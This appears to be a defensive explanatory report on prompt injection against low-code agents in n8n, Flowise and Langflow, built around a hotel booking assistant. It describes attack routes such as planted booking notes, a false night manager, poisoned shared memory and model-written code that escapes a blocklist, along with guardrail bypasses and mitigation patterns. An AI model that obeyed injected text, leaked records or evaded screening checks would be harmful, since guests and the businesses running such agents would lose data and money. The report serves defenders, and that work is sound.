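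The exercise shows that the route exists in n8n. The tool descriptions and the system message were both text that could influence the model, but neither could block a tool call. However, veganmosfet doesn't report the number of attempts, and newer models have since replaced the ones in the exercise, so we can't estimate from it how often the attack would work now.

*Pwning Agentic AI Part I*, by Sean Park, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro, describes agents that read support tickets and have access to a database. In one scenario, a ticket leads the agent to copy login tokens from the database into a public comment thread. In another, the attacker gets the effect of ransomware without installing any program, because the agent uses the database's own encryption functions to encrypt every customer's email address with a key that only the attacker has.

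Park also reports an attack in which hidden text in a passport image led an identity-checking agent to leak other customers' records. Trend Micro tried the attack on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. It succeeded fully or partly against nearly every vendor, which makes the problem harder to attribute to one weak model.

Park names no low-code platform, but his cases are a close analogue because an n8n builder can give an agent the same combination of incoming text and a Postgres tool. PostgreSQL can restrict which rows an agent reads, although Park says database access rules control only which tables it can read. Row restrictions help little when all users share one login, as at the hotel.

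Park says his opening scenario is "not hypothetical". His evidence is a ready-made PostgreSQL connector downloaded more than 100,000 times from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. The connector was meant to be read-only, but it contained a publicly known flaw that let a query bypass this restriction. Trend Micro reported it to Docker in January 2026, and the connector disappeared from Docker Hub shortly afterwards. The download count gives some idea of how many systems may have been exposed, but it doesn't show that anyone attacked them.

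### How many public n8n workflows are exposed

In *Comment and Control*, Fendley, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how common the weakness is by collecting all 9,154 templates in n8n's public gallery. Their program looked for workflows whose agent an outsider could reach, ran the candidates in isolated copies of n8n with fake credentials, and tried to hijack them, succeeding with eight.

In the n8n cases, an attacker could use chat messages to run commands of their choice on the database or on the server itself. The paper lists two of the eight individually, a database chat and a cybersecurity bot, and neither had any protection in its prompt or code. Both have the status "reported", with no acknowledgement or fix. The paper describes one attack in detail, on a Google tool that runs the Gemini model inside GitHub, a service where programmers store and test code. Google acknowledged and fixed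 that flaw.

Fendley and colleagues conclude that hijackable workflows are widespread. Their GitHub figures support this much better than their n8n figures do. They hijacked 4,174 of 112,568 GitHub workflows, or nearly 4%, compared with less than 0.1% of the n8n templates.

The n8n share probably understates the risk for agents that strangers can reach. The 9,154 templates include workflows with no agent, and the program counted only cases in which it completed an attack. A builder can also introduce a weakness by adding a public chat or a broader tool to a safe template.

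### When the model writes a program

Flowise's CSV Agent node answers questions about a table of data by having a model write a short Python program, which Flowise runs. This makes the node very flexible, but it lets an attacker do far more than a fixed tool would.

NVD's *CVE-2026-70477 Detail* (2026) describes the flaw in versions before 3.1.3:

1. The attacker sends a chat message containing an injection, and the node includes it in the prompt.
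2. The model answers with a harmful Python program.
3. Flowise checks the program against a blocklist, a set of forbidden code. The harmful program gets past it.
4. Flowise runs the program without a sandbox, meaning that nothing isolates it from the rest of the server.

The attacker's code then has the same rights as the account that runs Flowise, so it can probably reach other workflows on the server and their saved logins. GitHub gave the flaw a severity score of 9.5 out of 10. The attacker doesn't need to log in, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Flowise CSV Agent Prompt Injection Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026). Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting software flaws to their makers, reported this one on 23 April 2026 and published its own advisory in September, after the fix.

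Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-41264* describes an earlier flaw in the same node, with the same route from chat to code, and attributes it to the lack of proper sandboxing. Flowise fixed that flaw in version 3.1.0. However, GitLab's *CVE-2026-70477* (2026) shows that the researchers tested the later attack on version 3.1.1, where the program still ran without a sandbox. A good sandbox limits the damage from harmful programs that a blocklist misses because nobody anticipated them.

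### Platform flaws that need no prompt injection

The Flowise attack relies partly on ordinary software flaws. The injection gets the model to write the program, but the weak check and the missing sandbox let the program take over the server. Flowise can fix both flaws without making the model better at recognising attacks.

Attackers can exploit other recent flaws without using a model. One of them, CVE-2026-21858, affected n8n workflows that accept files through a web form. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) explains that the attack worked only if the form accepted uploads without checking their content type. An attacker could overwrite some of n8n's internal data, read files on the server and in some cases run code. n8n released a patched version on 18 November 2025 and published an advisory on 7 January 2026 that gave the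 flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

Langflow had a similar problem in autumn 2026. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) reports four flaws in all versions from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, fixed only in version 1.13.0. Two have a severity score of 9.8 and can be exploited without an account. One bypasses the login, and the other lets an attacker run code.

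A third Langflow flaw lets someone with a low-privileged account make Langflow's Agentic Assistant produce or submit code that runs commands on the server. If the attacker does this by prompting the assistant's model, the attack resembles the Flowise case. The flaw is harder to classify because IBM, which handles reports of Langflow flaws, doesn't explain the method in the description given by The Hacker News.

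The two kinds of attack need different defences. An approval gate or a condition in the hotel's workflow does little against an attacker who already controls the n8n server, but installing the patched version fixes that particular vulnerability. A gate or condition can help against the note in booking 4480, but the patch can't. An up-to-date n8n would still pass the note to the model, because the lookup tool is supposed to return it.

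CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. By 30 October 2026 it contained six Langflow flaws, but neither of the two new critical ones. The list is good evidence that criminals or spies attack low-code platforms, but it does not show whether they use prompt injection to do so.

### No confirmed loss so far

None of these accounts contains a confirmed case of a real organisation losing data or money through prompt injection of a low-code agent, though some headlines can suggest otherwise. The summary of OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI incidents, describes the flaws that Capsule discovered in Copilot Studio and Agentforce but names no victim.

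The closest evidence that these attacks are used in practice involves AI assistants rather than low-code agents. Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts that 31 companies in 14 industries had planted to bias what other people's assistants recommend. However, Microsoft illustrates the possible harm with a hypothetical example of a finance chief choosing a supplier.

The lack of a confirmed loss is only weak evidence that none has occurred. In Park's scenarios, the agent uses its own account and approved tools, so its actions look routine in the logs. In Capsule's Agentforce test, the employee saw no sign that records had left the company. A hotel in the same position might find out only when a guest complained.

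## The case for screening text and branching on the result

The easiest control to add to the hotel's workflow is a check between the chat trigger and the agent node. The check classifies each message, and a branch sends suspicious ones to a fixed reply instead of to the agent. The builder doesn't have to change the agent's instructions or tools, or request new access rights in the booking database.

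The companies that ship such checks make fairly modest claims for them. OpenAI calls the guardrail nodes in its visual workflow tool "an effective first wave of protection" but says they are not foolproof. Langflow's *Guardrails* describes the platform's component as an addition to other precautions "rather than as a sole safeguard". ScraperNode's *Guardrail AI inputs and outputs with GPT-4o-mini and n8n Guardrails*, a ready-made n8n workflow, calls the checks "the seatbelts of your AI workflow".

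The case for screening is still good because a message sent to the fixed reply never reaches the agent, so it can't cause a lookup, an update or an email. The check also adds fairly little computation. Moving booking 4471 to Friday already takes four runs of the model, and one check raises that to five.

Branching also makes the result visible. NeuralTrust, a security company with its own n8n node, says the node's verdict becomes "a branch you can see on the canvas" instead of a value the builder has to remember to test. In the ShareLeak attack, by contrast, Microsoft's safety mechanisms raised a flag, but the email was still sent.

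The British government screens text in GOV.UK Chat, its chatbot for questions about public services. According to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* (2026), a language model first checks whether the user's question is a jailbreak, an attempt to make a model break its rules. After the main model writes an answer, another model call checks it against numbered rules on matters such as personal data, illegal advice and political rhetoric, and returns the numbers of any that the answer breaks.

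### Detecting attacks and sorting requests

A builder can use a classifier to detect attacks or to route requests. An attack detector checks whether a text is an attempt to manipulate the model, and the workflow diverts the text if it is. An intent classifier identifies what the person wants, and the workflow sends each kind of request to a different agent with different tools.

OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* describes a typical attack detector. It looks for role-play as an unrestricted AI, disguised requests, appeals to exceptional circumstances and attempts to override the system's instructions. By design, it does not flag harmful requests that involve no manipulation. In OpenAI's example, a plain request for bomb-making instructions passes this check, and a separate moderation check has to catch it.

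At the hotel, a good detector may well flag a message in which the false night manager claims there is an emergency and says he must know who is in booking 4472. But if he writes only "When does booking 4472 arrive?", there is nothing to flag, because the real guest could send the same sentence. Tenable's researchers got three customers' card details out of their travel agent with similarly plain requests.

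Suppose the hotel also wants the assistant to refund deposits through Stripe. With intent classification, a model assigns each message one label from a fixed list, and a Switch node sends the message down the matching branch. This classification doesn't depend on recognising an attack.

| Label | What the branch contains |
|---|---|
| General question | Agent that can search the hotel's information sheet |
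| Booking enquiry | Agent with "look up booking" |
| Booking change | Agent with "look up booking", "update booking" and "send email" |
| Refund | Agent with "look up booking" and a refund tool |
| Anything else | Message to the front desk, no agent |

Guests who ask about breakfast or parking now talk to an agent that has no connection to the bookings, so it can't act on them however persuasive an injected instruction is. If most messages are of this kind, few reach a sensitive tool, and the hotel can use slower and stricter checks on those.

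The fixed list also limits what an attacker can make the classifier do. OpenAI argues that such lists remove the free text an attacker could use to pass instructions from one node to the next. At worst, an attacker can make the hotel's classifier return the label "refund", which an ordinary refund request would also produce.

The weakness of this design is that a direct attacker can choose the branch by choosing what to ask for, and the agent on that branch usually receives the original message along with its label. Sorting helps more against the note in booking 4480. The receptionist's question about an arrival time goes to the enquiry agent, which receives the note but has no email tool. If she had asked to change that booking, the note would have reached an agent that can send email.

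The separation between agents can fail in two ways. If all the agents share one memory, text from a conversation about parking can later appear in the refund agent's input. Guests also combine requests in one message, such as "What time is breakfast, and can you move us to Friday?", which fits two labels. The builder can have the workflow ask the guest to split the message, which is tiresome, or send it to the more powerful agent, which is what an attacker would want.

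### The Guardrails node

n8n has a ready-made screening block, which n8n's *Guardrails* documents. The builder chooses the text to check, usually with a formula that takes it from an earlier node, and one of two operations.

"Check Text for Violations" runs one or more checks. Text that passes every check goes to the Pass branch, and a single violation sends it to the Fail branch. "Sanitize Text" finds web links, personal data, secret keys (the passwords that programs use) or a pattern that the builder has defined, and replaces each with a placeholder without blocking the text.

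Some checks follow fixed rules. Others send the text to a language model, so the builder has to connect a chat model to use them. *Guardrails Node* (Gorbachev, 2026) divides the checks as follows.

| Check | Method | What the builder sets |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | Rules | Words to block |
| PII (personal data) | Rules | All types, or selected ones such as card numbers |
| Secret Keys | Rules | Strict, balanced or permissive |
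| URLs | Rules | Permitted sites and types of link |
| Custom Regex | Rules | A text pattern |
| Jailbreak | Model | Threshold; prompt optional |
| NSFW (unsuitable content) | Model | Threshold; prompt optional |
| Topical Alignment | Model | Permitted topic and threshold |
| Custom | Model | Prompt and threshold |

The rule-based checks are quick and predictable but don't account for meaning. A keyword check for "ignore" would catch some clumsy attacks, but it would also flag a guest who writes "please ignore my last message". The PII check works badly for the hotel if the builder leaves it on all types, because guests have to type their names and email addresses to get anything done. Sanitizing has a similar drawback, because the agent would receive a placeholder instead of the address where the guest wants the confirmation sent.

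The URLs and PII checks are more useful here. The URLs check treats every link as a violation unless the builder permits it, and few guests need to send a hotel a link. A PII check limited to card numbers could run on the assistant's replies. It might have caught the leak from Tenable's travel agent if the invented card numbers had a realistic format.

Langflow's component also has Pass and Fail outputs, and it sends a reason along with any text that fails. By default, it checks for personal data, passwords and jailbreaks. Prompt injection is a separate category that the builder has to select.

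### Whether a higher threshold is stricter

Each model-based check in n8n has a threshold between 0 and 1. For the jailbreak check, n8n defines this as the minimum confidence required to flag a message, but also says that a higher threshold is stricter. These statements contradict each other, because a node that flags only messages scoring at least 0.9 will flag fewer of them than a node with a threshold of 0.5.

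The definition is almost certainly right and the remark about strictness wrong. The newsletter article AI Fire's *My AI Almost Leaked A Password! How N8N Guardrails Saved Me* gives results for three messages at the default threshold of 0.7:

- A question about opening hours scored 0.0 and passed.
- A request to write to the user's boss and call him a bad manager scored 0.8 and failed.
- A demand to enter "Developer Mode" and list all system commands scored 0.95 and failed.

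The question about opening hours would have failed if text had to score at least 0.7 to pass. This evidence is thin, because AI Fire doesn't report results for the same messages at a second threshold. But Gorbachev also writes that a lower threshold is stricter and produces more false alarms, and OpenAI defines the threshold of its jailbreak check as the minimum score that triggers it. ByteChef, another low-code platform, blocks text that scores at or above its threshold, which also defaults to 0.7.

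The confusion is understandable because products use thresholds differently. In Cloudera's *LLM judge in Guardrails*, the threshold is a pass mark and the software blocks anything that scores below it, so a higher threshold is stricter. Langflow avoids the ambiguity by showing builders a strictness slider, whose value is 1 minus the stored threshold, so a stored threshold of 0.75 appears as a strictness of 0.25.

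A builder who raises the threshold to strengthen the check weakens it instead. The how-to site Optimize Smart labels thresholds of 0.8 to 0.9 "high security" and recommends them for public chatbots. The same guide acknowledges that a blunt attempt to override the instructions might pass at 0.9. A hotel that followed this advice would give its public page a more lenient check than the default.

For any version of the node, the builder can check whether a higher threshold is stricter or more lenient by sending a borderline message, such as the one about the boss, once with the threshold at 0.1 and once at 0.95. If the message fails at 0.1 and passes at 0.95, a higher threshold is more lenient.

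OpenAI suggests starting with a threshold of 0.7, raising it to 0.8 or 0.9 if harmless messages keep triggering the check, and lowering it towards 0.6 to catch subtler attacks. The score is only a number the model produces, so 0.8 doesn't mean an 80% chance of an attack. The message about the boss is rude but hardly a jailbreak, and angry hotel guests would write similar things.

### Where the check runs

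Checking the guest's message is the natural place to start, but it covers only part of the three routes through the booking assistant. The table compares it with checks in three other positions.

| Position of the check | False night manager | Note in booking 4480 | House rule saved to memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the message, before the agent | Yes, if the wording looks manipulative | No, the receptionist's question is harmless | Perhaps, on Monday |
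| On each tool result | No, the record is genuine | Yes | No |
| Before writing to memory | No | No | Yes |
| On the reply | Yes, if streaming is off | No, the email has gone | No |

The first and last positions are on the main path, where a builder can add a Guardrails node in a minute or two. ScraperNode's template has one in each. But its reply check looks for unsuitable content and secret keys, so it would miss a stranger's booking, which contains neither. The hotel would need a custom check, such as one that compares the booking number in the reply with the guest's own. To do this, the workflow must first establish who the guest is.

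Checking tool results takes more work in n8n because the builder has to turn "look up booking" into a small workflow, with a Guardrails node between the database and the result. "Sanitize Text" is promising here. If it removes email addresses from the notes field, the agent receives the attacker's request but no address to send anything to. The node must not remove the guest's own contact details, or confirmations will stop working. An attacker could also spell the address out in words, which a pattern may not match.

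Detecting the attack in the note is harder than removing the address. A jailbreak check will probably catch a note that tells the assistant to disregard its rules, but an attacker can avoid it by politely asking for a copy of the next few bookings. A custom check for any request addressed to the assistant would catch that, but it would also flag legitimate requests, such as a guest asking for the confirmation to be sent to a sister.

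The agent node writes to memory itself, before any later node runs. To screen the text first, the builder would have to detach the memory node and save the conversation with ordinary database nodes on the main path. Repeating the check that Monday's message already passed would add little, because the same check on the same text will usually give the same result. The check before saving should test for something else, such as whether the text sets a rule for other people's conversations. This check could be strict, because a guest has no legitimate reason to set such a rule.

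A workflow can also screen the tool call instead of the text. In an example from OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection*, a user asks about the weather in Tokyo, the model requests both a weather report and a money transfer, and the check stops the transfer because it is unrelated to the question. At the hotel, the same check should catch an email to an outside address when the receptionist asked only for an arrival time. It would not stop the false night manager, because he is the user and he asked for the lookup of booking 4472.

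OpenAI also applies the comparison to tool results. In its example, the weather tool also returns the user's bank balance, and the check blocks the result. The hotel's lookup always returns the whole record, so a strict version of the check would block nearly every result. The builder would do better to make the lookup return less of the record.

Checking text at every step would slow the chat down. For the change to booking 4471, using a model to screen the message, the three tool results, the stored exchange and the reply would add six model calls to the agent's four. OpenAI measured a median of about 1.5 seconds per check with GPT-4.1 mini, the default model in its benchmark, so six checks in a row would take about nine seconds. Gorbachev advises running the rule-based checks first, so that the text they reject never needs a model call.

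### The attacker's text reaches the check too

A rule-based check compares the text with a pattern that the text cannot alter. A model-based check puts the text in a prompt and has a second language model classify it, so the attacker's words can mislead that model just as they can mislead the agent's model. An attacker can write part of a message for the check and the rest for the agent.

n8n's own node had this kind of weakness. According to GitHub Advisory Database's *n8n has a Guardrail Node Bypass* (2026), a user of a workflow could write an input that bypassed the node's default instructions. The advisory contains no example, and its overall rating is moderate. n8n fixed the flaw in version 2.10.0, but the node still has to give the message to a model in order to classify it. One of the suggested stopgaps for older versions was to restrict the workflow to trusted users, which the hotel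 can't do with a public chat.

Builders can also weaken the check. ByteChef warns that a custom prompt replaces the entire built-in prompt, and that builders should keep the built-in instruction to treat the input as data. n8n also lets builders edit the jailbreak prompt and a general system message that governs thresholds and the format of the result. Someone who rewrites these instructions to get rid of false alarms could easily delete a sentence that was protecting the check.

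Unlike the agent, the check has no tools, so an attacker who manipulates it can cause at most a wrong verdict. Gorbachev recommends against using the same model and prompt for the check and the reply, because one weakness would then defeat both.

Langflow's "Rules + AI" method limits the damage further. The model can raise the risk score that the rules have assigned but can't overturn a block, so an attacker who manipulates the model still can't get a blocked message through. If the model's verdict is incomplete or malformed, Langflow blocks the text by default. It also returns an error for texts over 12,000 characters instead of checking only the beginning, which would let an attacker hide instructions at the end. The builder has to select this method because it isn't the default. The default method also looks for known jailbreak and injection phrases alongside its model checks, but Langflow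 describes the safeguards for malformed verdicts and long texts only for its newer methods.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Suppose the hotel's chat receives 10,000 messages in a season and 10 of them are attacks. The detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It would then flag about 100 harmless messages and 9 or 10 attacks. These figures are illustrative, but the pattern holds wherever attacks are rare.

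The detector catches 9.5 of the 10 attacks on average and flags about 100 (1%) of the 9,990 harmless messages. Fewer than one in eleven of the roughly 109 flags is therefore an attack. If the builder lowers the threshold until the detector catches 99% of attacks, and the false alarm rate rises to 5%, the hotel gets about 509 flags, of which 9.9 on average are attacks.

This effect makes OpenAI's published benchmark for its jailbreak check easy to misread. The benchmark used 4,000 conversations, half of them attacks. With GPT-4.1 mini set to catch 90% of the attacks, 96.8% of the flags were correct, which implies that the check flagged about 3% of the harmless conversations. At the hotel, the same detector would catch 9 attacks and raise around 300 false alarms, so only about 3% of its flags would be correct.

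In the benchmark, GPT-4.1 mini did not meet the assumed 95% detection rate and 1% false alarm rate. When it was set to catch 95% of the attacks, only 50% of its flags were correct, the same share as if it had flagged every conversation. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught none. The larger GPT-4.1 caught all of them at that rate but took about twice as long, with a median of three seconds.

GPT-4.1's near-perfect score may overstate its ability, because OpenAI used the same model to write the harmless conversations. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The attacks came from collections of jailbreaks, so the benchmark provides little evidence of whether a model would catch a polite request for someone else's booking. Tests in which attackers adapt to the filter are harder still.

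Misses matter more when the attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt has a 5% chance of passing the detector, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. For 50 attempts it is 92%. If the detector misses 1% of attempts instead, the chance for 20 attempts falls to 18%.

An attack that gets past the detector succeeds only if the agent also acts on the text. If the agent does so half the time, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 40%.

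Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help either side. Sending the same message again will usually produce the same verdict, so 20 near-copies give the attacker far fewer than 20 independent chances. But an attacker who gets the fixed reply learns which wording to avoid. OpenAI's check counters this by including up to ten recent turns of the conversation, so earlier attempts count against later ones. At the hotel, the attacker could remove that history by opening a new chat. Attacks through the notes field are slower, because every attempt needs a reservation and the attacker learns the result only if an email arrives.

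About 100 false alarms in 10,000 messages may be tolerable for the hotel, depending on what happens to those guests. One common mistake Gorbachev lists is a dead-end Fail branch, which leaves the user without a reply and the staff unaware of the request. Since nearly everyone on that branch is a genuine guest, it should reply with the front desk's phone number, forward the message to the staff, and log it.

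## The case for limiting what the agent can do

Supporters of limits assume that some injected text will get past the screening meant to block it, and that the model will sometimes follow the injected instructions. They therefore design the workflow so that the agent can't do serious harm even then.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), expects failures to continue. Programmers can prevent SQL injection, the attack on databases through web forms. But in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argues that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection completely, because language models don't separate instructions from data. He therefore calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy".

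He advises asking what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and then restricting those tools with ordinary software. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model. At the hotel, an attacker with direct access to the three tools could read and rewrite every booking and send any email from the hotel's mailbox.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, turn the same idea into a design rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". They doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current models can meet this standard, but argue that one built for a single application can.

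In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the developer who coined the term "prompt injection", distrusts screening products that claim to catch 95% of attacks because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". By contrast, if the "send email" action has no recipient field, an attacker can't choose where the email goes, however the attack is worded. Willison also notes that when researchers reported dozens of such attacks on commercial products, the vendors usually responded by closing the route through which the data left.

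Governments give similar advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, calls for strict least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task needs. Its examples of excessive access include an email assistant that can write to any inbox. It also advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which, read literally, would rule out the hotel's assistant. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC also says agents should have their minimum access for the shortest time required.

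Screening is still useful. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives model-based review a role in spotting doubtful cases, but says such checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically. It recommends placing each control as close as possible to the effect it limits, so a limit on payments belongs in the payment system.

### Which powers are dangerous together

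Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick test for the risk of data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker may have written, and a way to send information out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft.

The booking assistant has all three. Without "send email", it could not follow the note in booking 4480 and send records to an outside address. But the false night manager could still get information, because a chat reply also sends information out when the reader is a stranger.

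Willison says that the published design methods help developers but not end users who combine ready-made tools, and he tells those users to avoid the trifecta entirely. Low-code builders fall between these groups. They choose tools from a menu, but they can also set fixed values for a tool's fields or wrap it in a small workflow, so they have more options than he gives end users.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to other kinds of harm. It lists three properties:

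- **A:** the agent processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have at most two of them within one session. If a task needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve what the agent does.

Extending property C to cover changes matters for agents like the hotel's. Tenable's researchers got a free trip by changing a price, without needing to steal anything. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomes the extension for this reason and calls the rule the best practical advice while no reliable defence exists.

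However, he soon objected on Hacker News (as simonw, in *New prompt injection papers*) that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. If the hotel built a second agent that answered public enquiries by email and had no access to bookings, an attacker could still make it send a stranger a false payment request from the hotel's real address.

Meta's example also shows that counting properties takes judgement. Its imaginary travel assistant reads the web and holds a customer's private data, so it has A and B. Meta narrows C instead of removing it. The assistant may make reservations and payments if a person confirms them, and it may open web addresses from trusted sources but not ones it has constructed itself. The rule doesn't specify how much narrowing is enough.

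Memory also complicates the count. Meta defines a new session as one with a fresh context window, so the model's input starts empty. In the attack on the hotel's shared memory, Tuesday's conversation looks new to the guest, but the model's input already contains Monday's false house rule. Anything a memory node loads has to count as A if an outsider may have written it.

### Six patterns and the nodes that could build them

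Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns for limited agents and apply them to ten imagined applications, including a booking assistant. They base their argument on the designs and report no attack tests. Builders can implement most of the patterns with low-code nodes, although the agent node is often the wrong component to use.

In the **action-selector** pattern, the model translates a request into one of a few predefined actions and never receives the result. In n8n, a model call without tools returns a label, a Switch node reads it, and each branch performs a fixed action, such as resending the guest's confirmation. Copilot Studio builders can do something similar with topics that contain only fixed steps. This is stricter than sorting messages between agents, because no branch leads to an agent. The model never reads text from the database, so that text can't mislead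 it. Someone typing in the chat can still trigger any action on the list, so every action must be safe for that person to trigger.

In the **plan-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a fixed list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. To send today's schedule to a manager, for example, the list would be to read the calendar and then email that manager. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can change the text of the email but can't add a step or another recipient.

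n8n's agent node works the other way round, choosing each tool after it has received the previous result. A builder could instead have a model call return a list of steps and use a loop with a Switch node to carry them out. The hotel doesn't need even that, because it can write the plan for each type of request in advance: look up, update, confirm.

A fixed plan doesn't necessarily fix the inputs to each step. In one of the paper's examples, a file assistant has committed to only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. Injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

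In **map-reduce**, a separate model call processes each document and returns a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no, and a later step combines the answers. This suits low-code platforms, where builders often repeat a step for every row of a table. The hotel could run one call per booking note and have ordinary nodes compile tomorrow's list of cots and late arrivals. A malicious note could then falsify only its own line, provided the calls share no memory.

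In the **dual LLM** pattern, one model plans and has tools but never reads untrusted text. A second, "quarantined" model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software between them gives the planning model a placeholder, such as "value 1", instead of the text. The planning model can ask to send "value 1" to a customer, and the software inserts the real content only when the tool runs.

In n8n, a builder could make each tool a small workflow that saves outside text in a table and returns only a reference, which another tool would use to fetch the text. This works but is laborious, because n8n's agent node normally adds the whole tool result to the model's input. If the builder forgets to wrap one tool, untrusted text reaches the planning model directly. The final email can also still contain the attacker's words, which matters if a colleague or another agent acts on them.

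In the **code-then-execute** pattern, the model writes a complete program before it sees any untrusted data. The program calls the tools and passes outside text only to models that have no tools. CaMeL, a research system by Debenedetti and colleagues, follows this pattern. This is the only pattern that low-code builders can't reasonably assemble from standard blocks, because someone would have to program an isolated environment where the code can run with access only to approved tools. The Flowise CSV Agent, which also runs model-written code, is an example of what can happen without proper isolation.

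**Context-minimization.** The five patterns above offer little protection when the attacker is the user, which is the main worry for a public chat. Context-minimization removes the user's message once the system has extracted what it needs. In the paper's example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and tries to make it offer a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query, the system deletes the original message, and the model then writes the reply from the query's result.

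A builder can do this on n8n's main path with two model calls and a database node between them. The agent node is unsuitable because it keeps the guest's message in the model's input until the loop ends, and memory restores the message on the next turn. The values the first call extracts also need a fixed format, because an injection can survive in free text, such as the model's summary of a patient's symptoms in the paper's medical example.

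### Where the booking number comes from

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give their booking assistant only the user's own access, hide the descriptions of calendar entries from it, and process other outside text separately. The hotel can apply the same principles with simple components.

The first change is to identify the guest before the agent node runs. Guests now sign in on the hotel's website, which passes a session ID to the chat. A node after the chat trigger looks up the booking for that session in the hotel's login system. A visitor who invents an ID gets no match, and the workflow sends them to an agent that can answer only general questions.

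The builder then changes the tools of the guests' agent:

| Tool | What the model used to supply | What the model supplies now | What the workflow supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up booking | Any booking number | Nothing | Booking number from the session |
| Update booking | Booking number and any field | New dates and number of guests | Booking number and price |
| Send email | Recipient, subject and text | Nothing | Address, booking details and standard text |

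In the "look up booking" tool, the builder switches off the button that lets the model fill in the booking number and enters a formula that uses the verified number. The false night manager may still convince the model that he works there, but however often the model calls the tool, it will return only the booking he signed in with. Because each chat message starts a new run, the workflow repeats the session check for every message. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns about agents that check permissions only once, at start-up, and rely on that result after it is outdated.

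The verified number can also serve as the memory key. The attacker's house rule about copying every confirmation would then load only in conversations about the attacker's own booking.

Someone who gains access to a guest's account can still read that guest's booking, just as they could on the website. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a less obvious attack, in which the attacker tricks an honest guest into pasting a harmful prompt into the chat. The assistant then looks up the guest's own record, which it is allowed to read, and puts the details into a link or the address of an image. The details go to the attacker's server when the guest clicks the link, or as soon as the chat window displays the image. To prevent this, the hotel can block images in the chat window and allow only links to its own site.

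### Dates, guests and price

The "update booking" tool becomes a small workflow that accepts new dates and a number of guests. The workflow uses If nodes to check that the dates are in the future, that the room is free and that it has enough beds. Another node then calculates the price from the hotel's rate table, and the workflow saves the change only after these steps.

Suppose a room costs $90 on Thursday and $120 on Friday. Moving a one-night booking from Thursday to Friday raises the price by $30, whatever the guest or the model wrote. A request to set the price to zero has no effect because the tool has no input for a price.

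Tenable similarly advises Copilot Studio users to limit updates to specific fields, even if that means splitting the data into separate stores. The hotel can also give this workflow its own database login that can write to dates, guest numbers and prices but not to names, addresses or card details. The database would then reject a change to an email address even if a colleague later added that field to the tool by mistake.

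The attacker still controls the inputs to the calculation. If the price depends on the number of guests, someone can claim to be travelling alone and arrive with three others. They could also keep moving a booking between busy dates to stop other people from reserving the room, unless the workflow limits changes. An ordinary web form has the same problems, and the hotel can deal with them the same way.

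A chatbot may also make false promises. A guest could persuade the model to write that the stay is free, even when the record has the correct price. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe "screenshot attacks", in which a user gets a company's chatbot to write something embarrassing and publishes it. Here the screenshot could also lead to a dispute at the front desk. The workflow can insert the price from the database into a fixed sentence, but it can't easily stop the model from adding a promise elsewhere in its reply.

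### An email with no recipient field

The new email tool sends a standard confirmation. It takes the guest's address and the booking details from the same record, and the model can't change either.

The tool must take the booking details and the address from the same record. If it took them from different bookings, an attacker could have a stranger's details sent to their own address. The attacker must also be unable to change the address on file through the assistant, or they could replace it and then request a confirmation. Each of those steps could look acceptable on its own, so OpenAI recommends testing tools in combination. It gives access to sensitive data plus an external send as an example of a dangerous pair.

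The hotel should also avoid adding a "personal message" field to the email. The field would let injected text reach a guest in a genuine message from the hotel, perhaps with a request to pay a deposit again.

After this change, a fooled agent can only send guests unnecessary copies of their own confirmations. The hotel can prevent this too by taking the email tool away from the agent and having the update workflow send one confirmation after each successful change.

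This restriction also affects honest guests. The assistant can no longer send a copy to a guest's sister, for example, although the guest can forward the email. If enough guests want copies sent directly, the website could let them register a second address and confirm it through a link sent to the first.

### Separating the notes from the tools

A receptionist needs to open other people's bookings, so the staff assistant can't take a single booking number from the session. The hotel builds a separate workflow for staff, behind a login, and keeps the same limits on prices and emails. The note in booking 4480 is still dangerous, because the agent could read it while it has the receptionist's access rights.

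David C recommends a principle for such cases from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A model reading the note in booking 4480 should therefore have no more access than the guest who wrote it, even if a receptionist asked the question.

The hotel can achieve this by splitting the work between two models. The first is a plain model call that reads each note when a reservation arrives. It can't be an n8n agent node, since that node requires at least one tool. It fills in a form with fixed options:

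- Arrival: before 18:00, 18:00 to 22:00, after 22:00, or not stated
- Cot: yes or no
- Allergy mentioned: yes or no
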